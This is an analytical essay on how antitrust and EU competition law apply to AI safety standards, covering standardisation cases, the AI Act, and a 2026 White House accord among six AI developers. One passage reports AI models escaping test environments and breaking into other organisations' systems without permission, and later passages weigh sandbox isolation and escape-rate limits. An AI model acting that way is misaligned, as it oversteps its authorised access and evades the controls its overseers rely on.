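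The committee should also consider which models people can already download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. On questions about practical biological work, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, but other open-weight models did about as well, so withholding it would have achieved little. The committee could therefore let a developer publish a model that adds nothing to what attackers already have. It would also need to set an absolute limit on dangerous capabilities, because otherwise each release would justify releasing a slightly more dangerous model.

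Closed developers could still choose numbers in these rules that favour themselves, such as a limit just below what a competitor's next open-weight model is likely to score. Tse and colleagues say that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models, so there is no accepted figure to check a proposal against. The five should let a balanced committee that includes open-weight developers set the limits, and the committee should publish them and its evidence before anyone tests the models those limits will affect.

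## The cement standard case and the AI Act: EU law on standardisation

In the European Union, a company shut out by a standard can complain to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law. A Swedish cement company did this and lost in *EMC Development v Commission*, which the EU's General Court decided in 2010 and the higher Court of Justice upheld in 2011. EU law has since given some private standards a legal status that American ones do not have, and the EU's AI Act relies on such standards.

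### A new cement and the producers' committee

EMC Development had a method of making cement from ordinary Portland cement and other ingredients. In April 2000 CEN, one of the two organisations behind the AI committee JTC 21, adopted the European cement standard EN 197-1 at the Commission's request. Cement that met the standard could carry the CE marking, which shows that a product complies with EU law. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Competition Report* (2010), the standard strongly favoured a high proportion of Portland cement, which put EMC at a disadvantage.

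In a complaint registered in 2002, EMC alleged that the Portland cement producers had formed a cartel and used their trade association, Cembureau, to shape the standard. EMC pointed out that the chairman of TC 51, the CEN committee that wrote the standard, was a senior executive at a major cement company. It also claimed that the producers controlled 30 to 70 percent of the EU's concrete and aggregate makers, and stopped them from buying EMC's cement by threatening to cut off supplies. The Commission rejected the complaint in 2005, and EMC asked the General Court to annul that decision.

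EMC first argued that the procedure had been unfair. Under guidelines from 2001, the Commission accepted a standard if participation was unrestricted and transparent and nobody had to comply. The General Court found that Cembureau had done no more than normal lobbying, and that EMC had not shown that the association and the chairman worked together to exclude competing products. EMC's best points may have been that small groups had done some of the work informally and that nobody had invited it to comment, but it raised them too late.

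EMC then argued that the standard was binding in practice, because buyers expected it and some public contracts excluded other cements. The court answered that EMC had no evidence that the market had changed when CEN adopted the standard. Manufacturers could also get the CE marking for products outside the standard through a European technical approval.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *EMC Development AB v European Commission* (2011) dismissed the appeal, which it found "in many respects confused". It added that no rule of EU law presumes that harmonised standards generally breach competition law. Nor does EU law presume that such a standard is binding just because it can directly influence trade. (A harmonised standard is a European standard, requested by the Commission, that gives products meeting it a presumption of conformity with EU law.)

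The case supports standards committees less than it appears to, because the courts never examined for themselves whether the producers had captured TC 51. The Commission must consider a complaint carefully but need not investigate it, and the General Court corrects only manifest errors in a decision not to investigate.

Whether the market had changed is also a poor test of harm to a newcomer. If builders already preferred Portland cement, a standard could make that preference permanent without changing anyone's market share. EMC argued that the courts should consider the future effect on innovation, but the Court of Justice held that EMC had not explained why the precedent it cited was relevant.

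Disputes about the same committee, TC 51, have continued. In ECOS's *Joint Letter on the Draft Standardisation Request for cement* (2025), 19 signatories accuse it of refusing to write standards for several low-carbon cements because of unsubstantiated claims that the technology is immature. In February 2025, the Commission drafted a request for a standard on one group of them, alkali-activated cements, but by April it was asking only for a technical report. The signatories blame pressure from Portland cement producers and say the refusal "raises questions about compliance with EU competition law".

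These are one side's allegations, but the signatories point out that such cements are more than 50 years old and that Britain, the United States and Canada have developed standards for them. As in the SawStop case, a committee can hurt a new product just by declining to act. The signatories asked the Commission to write the standards itself if CEN kept refusing.

### Article 101

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is roughly the EU equivalent of Section 1 of the Sherman Act. It prohibits agreements between companies, and decisions by their associations, that may affect trade between EU countries and have the object or effect of restricting competition. An agreement that breaches it is automatically void. At the time of the EMC case, the provision was Article 81 of an earlier treaty.

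Article 101 also covers "concerted practices", in which companies reach no agreement but knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition. If the heads of two AI laboratories privately told each other when they planned to release their next models, and both then delayed, a regulator might not need to prove that either had promised anything. This makes private conversations around a public safety pledge riskier in Europe.

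An agreement restricts competition "by object" if it is harmful by its very nature, in which case nobody has to prove its effects. For other agreements, the Commission or a claimant must show an appreciable effect on price, output, quality, choice or innovation. The companies can then try to justify the agreement under Article 101(3). They must show four things:

- The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
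- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- The restrictions are indispensable to that benefit.
- The agreement does not allow the companies to eliminate competition.

This order differs from the American rule of reason. Under Article 101, benefits are weighed against harm only at the last stage, where the companies have the burden of proof. The benefits must go to consumers in the relevant market, so developers would again have trouble relying on benefits to third parties.

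### The Commission's safe harbour for standards

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023) contain a chapter on standardisation, which covers agreements between individual companies as well as the work of recognised standards bodies. A standard will generally not restrict competition if it meets four conditions.

**Unrestricted participation** requires that all competitors in the affected markets be able to take part, including in the preparatory work. The rules for allocating votes must be objective and non-discriminatory.

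**A transparent procedure.** Stakeholders must be able to find out in good time about planned, current and finished work.

**No duty to comply.** Participants must stay free to sell products that do not meet the standard.

Anyone who wants to use the standard must be able to get it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Before the standard is adopted, participants who want their patented technology included must promise irrevocably and in writing to license the patents on such terms. They must also disclose in good faith which of their patents may be essential. SawStop's critics complained that the American table-saw rule lacked such a licensing promise.

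These conditions are in one way less strict than ANSI's rules, because they don't require balance. A European committee with eight AI developers among its twelve members could qualify for the safe harbour if every other developer had been free to join and the voting rules were fair. Smaller developers could argue their case and still lose every vote.

The safe harbour is also more useful to companies than the American statute of 2004, because it applies to the agreement and so to everyone who made it, not just to the standards body.

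### When a standard falls outside the safe harbour

A standard that fails one or more of the conditions is not presumed unlawful, but the parties have to assess its likely effects themselves. If they have no market power, or if several voluntary standards compete effectively, the agreement is unlikely to do harm. High market shares do not by themselves prove harm, since a standard is often more useful when more of the industry adopts it.

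The guidelines accept that a body may limit participation if it could not otherwise have adopted the standard, or for a short time to make quick progress, as long as all competitors can get involved at the major milestones. In 1986, the Commission considered the X/Open Group, a group of computer companies working on common software standards. It found that members had an unfair advantage because they could influence the standards and use them before outsiders saw them. It still granted an exemption, because admitting every willing company would have made the work unmanageable and the group intended to publish its results as quickly as possible. The Frontier Model Forum could make a similar argument for drafting in a small group, but would have a weaker one for keeping the results to its members.

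The guidelines also give an example that resembles the SawStop and open-weight disputes. In the example, most companies in an industry help write a widely used safety standard. Its specification excludes a newcomer's product "without any objective justification", even though the standards body's technical committee recognises that the product performs equally well. The Commission says such a standard is likely to restrict competition and unlikely to qualify for exemption under Article 101(3).

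An AI developer could use this example against a standard that accepts only one kind of safeguard. Suppose a committee requires a filter on users' requests, although its own experts have found that a start-up's monitor on the model's answers blocks just as many attacks. The start-up would have a good case, but a much weaker one if the experts had only disagreed. The six open-weight developers in the previous section would have to overcome a real difference, which is that nobody can recall published weights. The five leaders would call that difference an objective justification.

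The guidelines are stricter about enforcement:

- If a national association of manufacturers sets a standard and presses others not to sell products that fail it, the agreement restricts competition by object. The same is true if established producers collude to keep a new technology out of an existing standard.
- Making a standard compulsory for a whole industry is "in principle not indispensable", so the companies would struggle to justify it under Article 101(3).
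- Giving one body the exclusive right to test products may also restrict competition. The companies may be able to justify this for a limited period, for example while the body recovers large start-up costs, but its fees must be reasonable and proportionate to the cost of testing.

Government encouragement is no defence. Companies are exempt only if the law requires their conduct or leaves them no room to compete. The guidelines specifically mention companies that agree to regulate themselves because public authorities encouraged them to. American law treats informal encouragement the same way.

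A recent case suggests that a boycott is still hard to prove. Bategu, which makes anti-vibration parts for trains, claimed that its product met a European fire-safety standard. It accused five train and rail-vehicle manufacturers of colluding to say that no suitable compliant part existed, so that they could keep buying other parts. The Commission rejected the complaint in February 2023, and the General Court upheld that decision on 10 December 2025, as LexBlog reports. The manufacturers had separate, plausible explanations. Siemens, for instance, had had bad experiences with Bategu, and Alstom's purchasing staff did not know about its products. Even a breach of the fire standard would not have proved a boycott. If every leading AI laboratory declined to buy a company's safety tool, that company would have the same difficulty proving a boycott as Bategu did, and as SawStop did in the United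 States.

### The copper fittings that needed a private certificate

EMC might have done better under Article 34 of the Treaty, which prohibits restrictions on trade in goods between EU countries. Courts normally apply it to governments, but in *Fra.bo* (2012) the Court of Justice applied it to a private certifier.

Fra.bo, an Italian company, made copper fittings for water pipes. DVGW, a private non-profit body, wrote technical standards for the German water industry and certified products that met them. DVGW changed the relevant standard to require that fittings survive 3,000 hours in boiling water, then cancelled Fra.bo's certificate when the company did not provide satisfactory test results. The German state neither funded DVGW nor had a decisive influence over it.

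The Court of Justice gave three reasons for applying Article 34 anyway. German law treated products with DVGW's certificate as compliant, and DVGW was in practice the only body able to certify the fittings, according to European Law Blog's *Case C-171/11 Horizontal Effect of Article 34 TFEU* (2012). Almost all German buyers also chose certified fittings. DVGW could therefore decide who entered the German market.

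The Court took a more realistic view of a "voluntary" standard than the General Court had in EMC's case, though it did not say that the boiling-water test was unjustified. Fra.bo could in theory have asked an independent expert to assess its fittings, but the Court dismissed this alternative because of its cost and administrative difficulty. EMC, by contrast, had lost partly because another route to approval existed.

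The two rulings applied different laws, so *Fra.bo* did not overrule *EMC*. But a company excluded by a near-compulsory certificate now has good reason to rely on free movement as well as competition law, because a free-movement claim does not require proof of a conspiracy. A developer that sells access to a model over the internet would probably have to use the Treaty's parallel rules on services.

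### Private standards become part of EU law

*The New Approach to the New Approach* (Schepel 2013) explains how harmonised standards came to matter so much. In the early 1980s, the EU tried to write detailed technical rules for one product after another. One directive on protective structures for narrow tractors ran to 43 pages. In 1985 governments changed course, and EU laws began to set only "essential requirements", leaving the technical details to private standards bodies. A manufacturer could meet these requirements without following the standards, but it would then have to prove this itself.

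For years the Commission insisted that harmonised standards were private and voluntary and that it did not approve their contents. A 2012 regulation undermined this position by requiring the Commission to publish a reference to a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal if the standard satisfied the legal requirements it was meant to cover. Schepel argued that publication had thus become an official decision that companies could challenge in court.

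He was unhappy about it. He accepted that private interests dominated standards bodies and that these bodies worked largely behind closed doors, but he feared that lawsuits from every disappointed manufacturer would paralyse the system. He also doubted that judges could assess the technical questions, and asked of the Court of Justice, "Does it even know what a kiloNewton is?"

The Court went further in *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), a building contractor's dispute with its crushed stone supplier. It held that a harmonised standard is "part of the law of the Union", as Johansen's *When the technical meets the political* recounts. The Court could therefore interpret the standard, even though a private body had written it.

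People still had to pay to read these standards. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four of them. The Commission refused, and the General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice reversed that judgment because it found an overriding public interest in disclosing standards that form part of the law.

The standards bodies read the judgment narrowly. CEN-CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) stresses that the Court did not disturb copyright in the standards. The ruling still helps small AI developers, which can ask the Commission for a harmonised standard without paying for it. But it covers only finished standards, so a developer that first reads a standard this way is too late to change it.

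### Harmonised standards under the AI Act

The AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, on matters like data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Under Article 40, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers, once the Commission has published the standard's reference. The article also applies to general-purpose models, and under it, participants in standard setting should help ensure a balanced representation of interests.

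The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025. JTC 21, which is drafting them, missed that date. Its first draft written specifically for the Act, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025. The same month, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to finish the most delayed standards, aiming for the last quarter of 2026. Small groups of experts could complete the drafts, and a standard that won the vote after public comment could be published without the usual final vote.

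The delay was a main reason for postponing the law's high-risk duties. These were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety laws. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

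The faster procedure is probably compatible with the Commission's guidelines, which allow a small group to work quickly if competitors can take part at the major milestones. Public comment is one of those milestones. But a change a small group makes after public comment would be harder to defend, because a developer it excludes might have no later vote in which to oppose it.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55 percent of JTC 21's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. This is well above ANSI's one-third guide, but the comparison is rough because the companies include buyers of AI systems as well as builders, and a consultant may work for either. The figure shows that business is heavily represented, but it doesn't show that AI developers control the committee.

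CEN's members, which adopt European standards, are national standards bodies rather than individuals. Nineteen of them adopted the cement standard in 2000. A company that wanted to pack the vote as the steel producers did in *Allied Tube* would have to win over several national committees, which would be harder, though perhaps also less visible. CEN-CENELEC's *Compliance with competition law* warns that members and stakeholders are not exempt from competition law when they help develop standards.

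Suppose a start-up sells software for screening job applicants, and a harmonised standard requires a person to confirm every rejection before the applicant hears of it. The start-up instead has people check a random sample each day and lets any applicant demand a human review. It believes this catches more mistakes, because staff who must confirm thousands of rejections soon stop reading them. The start-up has three options.

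The law allows the start-up to stay outside the standard and prove that its own method meets the Act's requirement for human oversight, but large employers may still insist on the standard. The start-up can also complain under Article 101. It would need evidence that competitors colluded against its method, or that they excluded an equally good one without objective justification. After *EMC*, it should keep records of customers who were ready to buy before the standard appeared and then changed their minds.

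The start-up's third option is to ask the General Court to annul the Commission's decision to publish the reference to the standard. This challenges the standard's legal effect directly and requires no proof of collusion, but the start-up would have to act within about two months and show that the decision directly concerned it. Schepel thought almost any excluded manufacturer could show direct concern.

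Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission may also bypass the standards bodies and write "common specifications" itself if they refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. These specifications give the same presumption of conformity. The signatories of the cement letter wanted the Commission to use a comparable power.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

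The EU took a faster route for general-purpose models, including frontier models. The Act let the Commission's AI Office organise a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from about a thousand participants. The Commission published the code in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter concerns only the most capable models. A developer can rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act until a harmonised standard is available.

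Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that do not sign must show the Commission that they comply in some other way.

The code carries less competition risk than a standard that the leading developers write together. Developers could comment on the code but did not write it, each decided separately whether to sign, and each made its commitment to the Commission instead of to its rivals. The fact that some refused to sign also suggests that the code was voluntary in practice.

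The code does not protect its signatories' later conduct from competition law. The Act does not require developers of general-purpose AI models to use the code to meet their obligations, so the exemption for conduct that the law compels would not apply. If five signatories agreed to read a vague clause as a ban on releasing model weights, or told cloud companies to drop developers that had not signed, they would have made their own agreement, and the Commission's encouragement of the code would not excuse it.

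### How EU law differs from US law

The EU has no equivalent of the American statute that limits damages against standards bodies. It has less need for one, because a successful claimant in Europe normally recovers its actual loss plus interest rather than three times the loss. The larger threat is a fine of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

Companies in Europe can also read the regulator's views in advance, while the US agencies have not replaced the guidelines they withdrew in 2024. The Commission's guidelines have a chapter on standard setting, with worked examples. They do not bind the courts, but the General Court was willing to apply the earlier version in *EMC*, and EMC had accepted that the guidelines were relevant. The guidelines also have a chapter on agreements with sustainability goals but none on AI safety, so developers that want to coordinate a pause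 would still have little specific guidance.

US and EU law differ most in how a private standard gains legal force. In the United States, a legislature or an official may adopt the standard, and Noerr-Pennington immunity then covers the companies that asked for its adoption. In Europe, the AI Act itself gives a standard legal effect once the Commission publishes a reference to it. An excluded developer can challenge the Commission's decision to publish in court, whereas Indian Head's only remedy for sales lost because of state electrical codes was to persuade the states to change them.

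## The White House accord: six companies' minimum standards tested against the law

The developers that signed the EU's code of practice made their promises to the European Commission under a statute. The closest American equivalent, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is a short document with no statutory basis. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026). In December the six companies promised to have minimum standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027.

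### What the six companies signed

The accord fills one page, plus a page of signatures. Its subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

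- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
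- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

The language about hacking followed several embarrassing disclosures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had admitted that some of their models had also got out of the systems built to test them.

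The six companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards and work out best practices. For antitrust purposes, this promise matters more than the four layers because it requires the companies to act together, whereas a company can hire an auditor on its own.

Nobody announced a way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026). But under the accord's text, each company's own team, auditor and board do the checking, which is legally much safer than competitors inspecting one another. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the companies' leaders had drafted the principles themselves. That statement would make it harder to argue in court that the government wrote the accord and the companies merely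 accepted it.

The signatories differ from the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but did not sign, while Nvidia and xAI signed without being members. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, nonetheless met Trump with the other executives. Unlike the other signatories, Nvidia mainly sells the chips that other companies use to train and run their models.

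### The December deadlines

Trump assigned oversight of the accord to a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The task force began work in October with a 120-day deadline and told laboratories to report incidents, warning, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

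On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed the first dates, which Stan sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026):

| What each company promised | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
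| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene independent directors to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The last commitment is weaker than the others because the companies only "aim" to meet it. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The order is also awkward, because each company must hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor will presumably check.

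The companies have 59 days between the meeting and the January deadline. Each has enough time to write down what it already does, but a balanced committee would barely have time to approve a common standard, even under ANSI's provisional procedure, and the companies have no such committee ready.

### Six standards or one?

In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House described the January commitment as "minimum internal standards for internal controls". It did not make clear whether the six companies would share the same minimums or each write its own.

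Separate standards for each company are the more natural reading for January. The repeated word "internal" supports this reading, as does the promise that each company's board committee will review "its compliance with the Accord". Stan also describes the dates as commitments by "each company". But "minimum" often refers to a standard that applies to a whole group, and the accord already has the six companies meeting to establish standards. They could still write a common minimum and stay within the wording, or begin with six documents and merge them at later meetings.

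There is probably an agreement in either case. The companies signed a joint commitment, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that developers were "moving together as one". The companies could answer that each made its promise to the president, not to the others, though the word "joint" in the subtitle weakens that argument.

If each company writes its own standard, the six have agreed only that each will have one. Each must have controls, an auditor and board oversight, but it still decides what to test, what result is good enough and when to release. This seems unlikely to restrain trade. If the minimums are common to all six, the companies have also agreed on their content, and a court could examine every item for its effect on competition.

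Separate standards could still lead to a lawsuit if they were suspiciously alike. Suppose all six companies announce on 31 January that they will isolate test environments from the internet and keep records of what their agents do. That would be weak evidence of an agreement, since they were all responding to the same incidents. But suppose all six also announce that they will withhold any agent that tries to leave its test environment more than once in 10,000 runs. Nobody has shown that 10,000 is the right number, so six engineering teams would be unlikely to choose it independently. Under *Twombly*, a plaintiff could use the matching figure and the regular meetings to plausibly allege an agreement.

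An invitation from a third party can also support a finding of agreement. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked them to put the same restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The distributors mostly complied. There was no direct evidence that they had talked to one another, but the Supreme Court upheld the finding that they had conspired, because each had taken part knowing that the plan called for joint action. A White House request to six named companies shares some of these features. The important difference is that a distributor acting alone risked losing business to the others, while an AI company has good reasons of its own to stop its agents from breaking into other people's systems.

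A company that wants to keep its standard separate should therefore write it before discussing the details with the others, and keep dated drafts. An audit firm that works for three of the six could easily pass one client's unfinished plans to another, so audit contracts should prohibit this.

### No protection from the 2004 Act

None of the bodies connected with the accord meets the 2004 Act's definition of a standards development organization. The companies don't qualify because the definition excludes participants in standard setting. Their regular meetings don't qualify as long as only the six attend, because a group without users, independent researchers or smaller developers lacks the required balance of interests. The task force is part of the government, and it has asked the companies to write standards instead of writing any itself through a consensus procedure.

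*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may allow industry leaders to establish a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton knows this model well from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA. If the founders gave the new organisation open membership, a balanced committee and proper appeals, it could claim the rule of reason and single damages for itself, but the six companies would remain exposed. Clayton's permission would not give the organisation the legal backing that FINRA has.

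The companies could get more direct protection from the research law that MLCommons uses. The accord itself is a poor basis for a notice under that law because it concerns controls and audits, not joint research. If the companies relied on it anyway, the 90-day filing period would end on 28 December 2026. A better basis would be a separate agreement for a defined project, such as building a shared test of whether agents escape from their test environments. The notice would then cover building the test but not a promise to sell only models that pass it.

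### What the president's signature does not do

Noerr-Pennington immunity may protect the companies later, but it does not cover what they are doing now. In the accord they accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). If the six ask Congress for such a law, they are immune from antitrust liability for asking and for the losses the law causes.

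The controls due in January are different because the companies are not asking anyone for anything. The government has not imposed the controls either. The accord created no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. A plaintiff would quote that remark to show that the companies made the decisions. The task force's warning about taking responsibility sounds more like an order, but a company could ignore it without breaking the law.

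Only Congress can exempt companies from the Sherman Act, so a president cannot suspend it by signing a document with them. This is true even though the president ranks far above the oil officials in *Socony-Vacuum*, who encouraged a price-fixing scheme without the authority to approve it.

An existing law, section 708 of the Defense Production Act, might cover some common AI safety standards. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims for actions they take under such an agreement. Among other strict conditions, the Attorney General must consult the FTC's chairman, then find in writing that no less anticompetitive agreement could reasonably achieve the purpose, and publish that finding in the *Federal Register*. The Act counts protecting critical infrastructure as national defence, so a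 common control against AI-assisted hacking might well qualify. A common rule on chatbots that flatter their users would be much harder to qualify.

Under this procedure, someone would have to ask, before the agreement took effect, whether the companies needed it. If six separate standards would work just as well, the companies should not get the defence.

### The FTC chairman at the table

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson is a vice chair of the task force and attended the meeting on 3 December. Gibson (2026), in *US taskforce aims to regulate renamed AI*, listed him among the task force's members in early October. The companies may be reassured that one of the country's two main antitrust enforcers helped set their deadlines.

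Ferguson's attendance should not reassure the companies much. It is not a decision of the FTC, and the FTC does not speak for the Department of Justice, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. A later chairman could see the same conduct differently. Courts are also very reluctant to stop the government from enforcing a law just because an official once seemed to approve of a company's conduct.

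Ferguson has also shown little sympathy for joint action by the leading developers. In personal remarks weeks before the accord, Ferguson urged everyone to be deeply suspicious of firms that wanted both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Joining the task force is consistent with those remarks, since the accord gives the companies no exemption. But the remarks suggest that Ferguson would object if the regular meetings turned to release dates or rules for outsiders.

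The FTC is less likely to sue over the January standards while Ferguson, its chairman, helps to oversee them. If a private plaintiff sues and the court applies the rule of reason, the companies can also show that they worked in view of an enforcer, which is some evidence that they had nothing to hide. But Ferguson's role also makes the FTC a less convincing judge of the standards. A small developer that loses business because of them may hesitate to complain to an agency whose chairman took part in the process.

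Ferguson could do more good by putting in writing what the six companies may and may not discuss at their meetings. With the old guidelines gone, even two pages would help them more than having him attend.

### How the rule of reason would come out

If each company writes its own standard, a lawsuit would almost certainly fail at the first step, where the plaintiff would have to prove that an agreement to have controls, an auditor and a board committee had raised prices, cut output or made products worse. The six companies bear the costs themselves, and nobody outside the accord has to do anything.

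A common floor takes more analysis. Imagine that the six agree on the following:

- They will test agents only in environments isolated from the internet.
- They will keep a log of everything an agent does on outside systems.
- They will let an independent evaluator check each new model for knowledge useful in making chemical weapons, and wait for the result before release.

The companies could easily defend the first two items. A bank that lets an agent work on its network wants to know that the agent will stay within its authorized areas, so these standards benefit customers in the market where the developers compete. Huang made this argument at the White House when he said that "Safety is how trust is earned", as quoted by Basu in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). He was claiming that safer products sell better, and a court can consider that kind of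 claim after *Professional Engineers*.

The third item is harder to justify. Most customers have no interest in chemical weapons and would gain little from the check, however much everyone else gains. The check also delays sales. A one-week delay may be too small to matter, but if only one evaluator can do the work and the wait for each model is three months, the agreement begins to look like a limit on output, and a plaintiff would ask for the per se rule.

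A plaintiff who proved harm could then use the accord's ambiguity at the third step of the rule of reason, where six separate published standards would be the obvious less restrictive alternative. Each company would say what it does, buyers would compare, and a company with better controls could win customers. The companies would reply that a buyer such as a hospital cannot compare six documents that measure different things. That is a strong argument for a common method of testing and reporting, but a weaker one for a common pass mark.

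Companies can also use a joint standard to avoid competing on safety, by treating its minimum as a maximum. In 1969 the Department of Justice accused the big American car makers of having agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. They settled without admitting it. The six AI companies could end up doing something similar without any bad intention. Suppose one of them now pays for an outside security test every month because its customers value it, and another does so every quarter. If the common minimum is one test a year, and the companies come to understand that nobody will advertise more than the minimum, both will probably test less. To avoid this, the six should state in the standard that every company may exceed the minimum and tell customers about it.

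**Auditors in short supply.** The six companies are all hiring auditors by the same date. Suppose only twelve firms can competently audit a frontier model, and each of the six signs exclusive contracts with two of them. A smaller developer whose customers want an audit would then have nobody to hire. If each company signed its contracts for its own reasons, there is no agreement among them that could violate Section 1. Dividing the auditors among themselves at one of their meetings would be an agreement, and it would harm a competitor without improving safety. The companies can avoid the problem by not asking for exclusivity.

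**Nvidia's chips.** The most serious danger is that the signatories include both a chip supplier and five of its customers. A developer that can't get chips is in much the same position as Radiant Burners' customers, who couldn't get gas. If the six agreed that Nvidia would sell its newest chips only to developers with audited controls, a court might well apply the per se rule, because the other five would be helping to cut off their own competitors. Nvidia may decide for itself whom to supply, but a decision it made soon after meeting with the other five would look like a joint one. Nvidia should therefore leave the room if the others discuss companies outside the accord.

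The accord as signed should therefore survive an antitrust challenge, and so should common minimum standards limited to testing, record-keeping and disclosure. It is uncertain whether common limits on when a company may release a model would survive. The companies would probably lose if they enforced the standards against outsiders.

### Four ways of writing AI safety standards

| | Accord signatories' meetings | ISO/IEC SC 42 | MLCommons | Frontier Model Forum |
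|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Six AI companies | National standards bodies | Companies and academics | Six AI companies |
| What it produces | Standards and best practices | International standards | Benchmarks | Published advice, and threat reports for members |
| Statutory relief | None | Good claim to the 2004 Act's protection | Files as a research venture | Could not qualify under the 2004 Act as now constituted |
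| Main antitrust danger | Shared controls become limits on sales | Large companies dominate national delegations | Members agree to sell only models that score well | Buyers cannot ignore the advice, or outsiders need the reports |

The 2004 Act covers international as well as domestic bodies, so SC 42 has a good claim to its protection. Of the four routes in the table, the signatories chose the fastest but the least protected. They can reduce their antitrust risk by using the other bodies for the common parts. Each of the six could adopt its own controls in January, use an MLCommons benchmark to measure how often agents leave their test environments, and send anything they want the whole industry to follow to a balanced committee. SC 42's process would be too slow for January, but the December commitments don't require an industry-wide standard by then.

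### Do the companies need more protection?

Several writers think antitrust law gets in the way of useful work on AI safety. Felstead wants Congress to allow even some agreements to restrict output. In *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, Cullen O'Keefe looks for a way for the industry to regulate itself within existing law, through ethics rules that a professional body adopts. In a 2021 law review article, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined a range of proposals for cooperation between AI companies, mainly under EU law. They found real tensions with competition law but thought companies could reduce many of them by designing the cooperation carefully.

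Of the three proposals, careful design is the most relevant to the January standards, and it does not require a new law. An exemption for agreements to restrict output mainly concerns slowing down, which the accord does not promise to do. An ethics rule from a professional body would bind engineers, but the accord's signatories are companies.

The sceptics have a good point about incentives. The six companies include most of the strongest American developers, and they would benefit most from any exemption for safety standards. They would also know far more than a regulator about which safeguards are necessary. Ferguson's suspicion is therefore reasonable, though it proves nothing about any particular standard. Most of the Chamber of Commerce's November panel also opposed an exemption.

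A safe harbour granted by the agencies is a middle course. Andreessen Horowitz's proposed version would leave out firms with market power in highly concentrated industries. It might therefore exclude the six signatories, as the 20 percent limit in the old guidelines would probably have done. Excluding such firms makes sense for most joint projects, but for AI safety it leaves out the companies whose models are most likely to need common controls.

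The agencies could instead copy the European approach and set conditions on how companies write and use a standard, with no limit on their size. A safe harbour for frontier-AI safety standards might require that:

- the companies publish the standard, and any developer can use it without joining the group
- each company stays free to set its own prices and release dates, and to do more than the standard asks
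- auditors keep each company's results and plans from the others
- the standard lapses after two years unless a balanced committee has adopted it.

The last condition goes beyond the EU's rules, which do not require balance. It would let the largest companies act quickly in an emergency without leaving them in permanent control of the standard. The conditions would cover a common method for testing whether agents stay within their limits, but not a three-month queue before release or an arrangement over chips.

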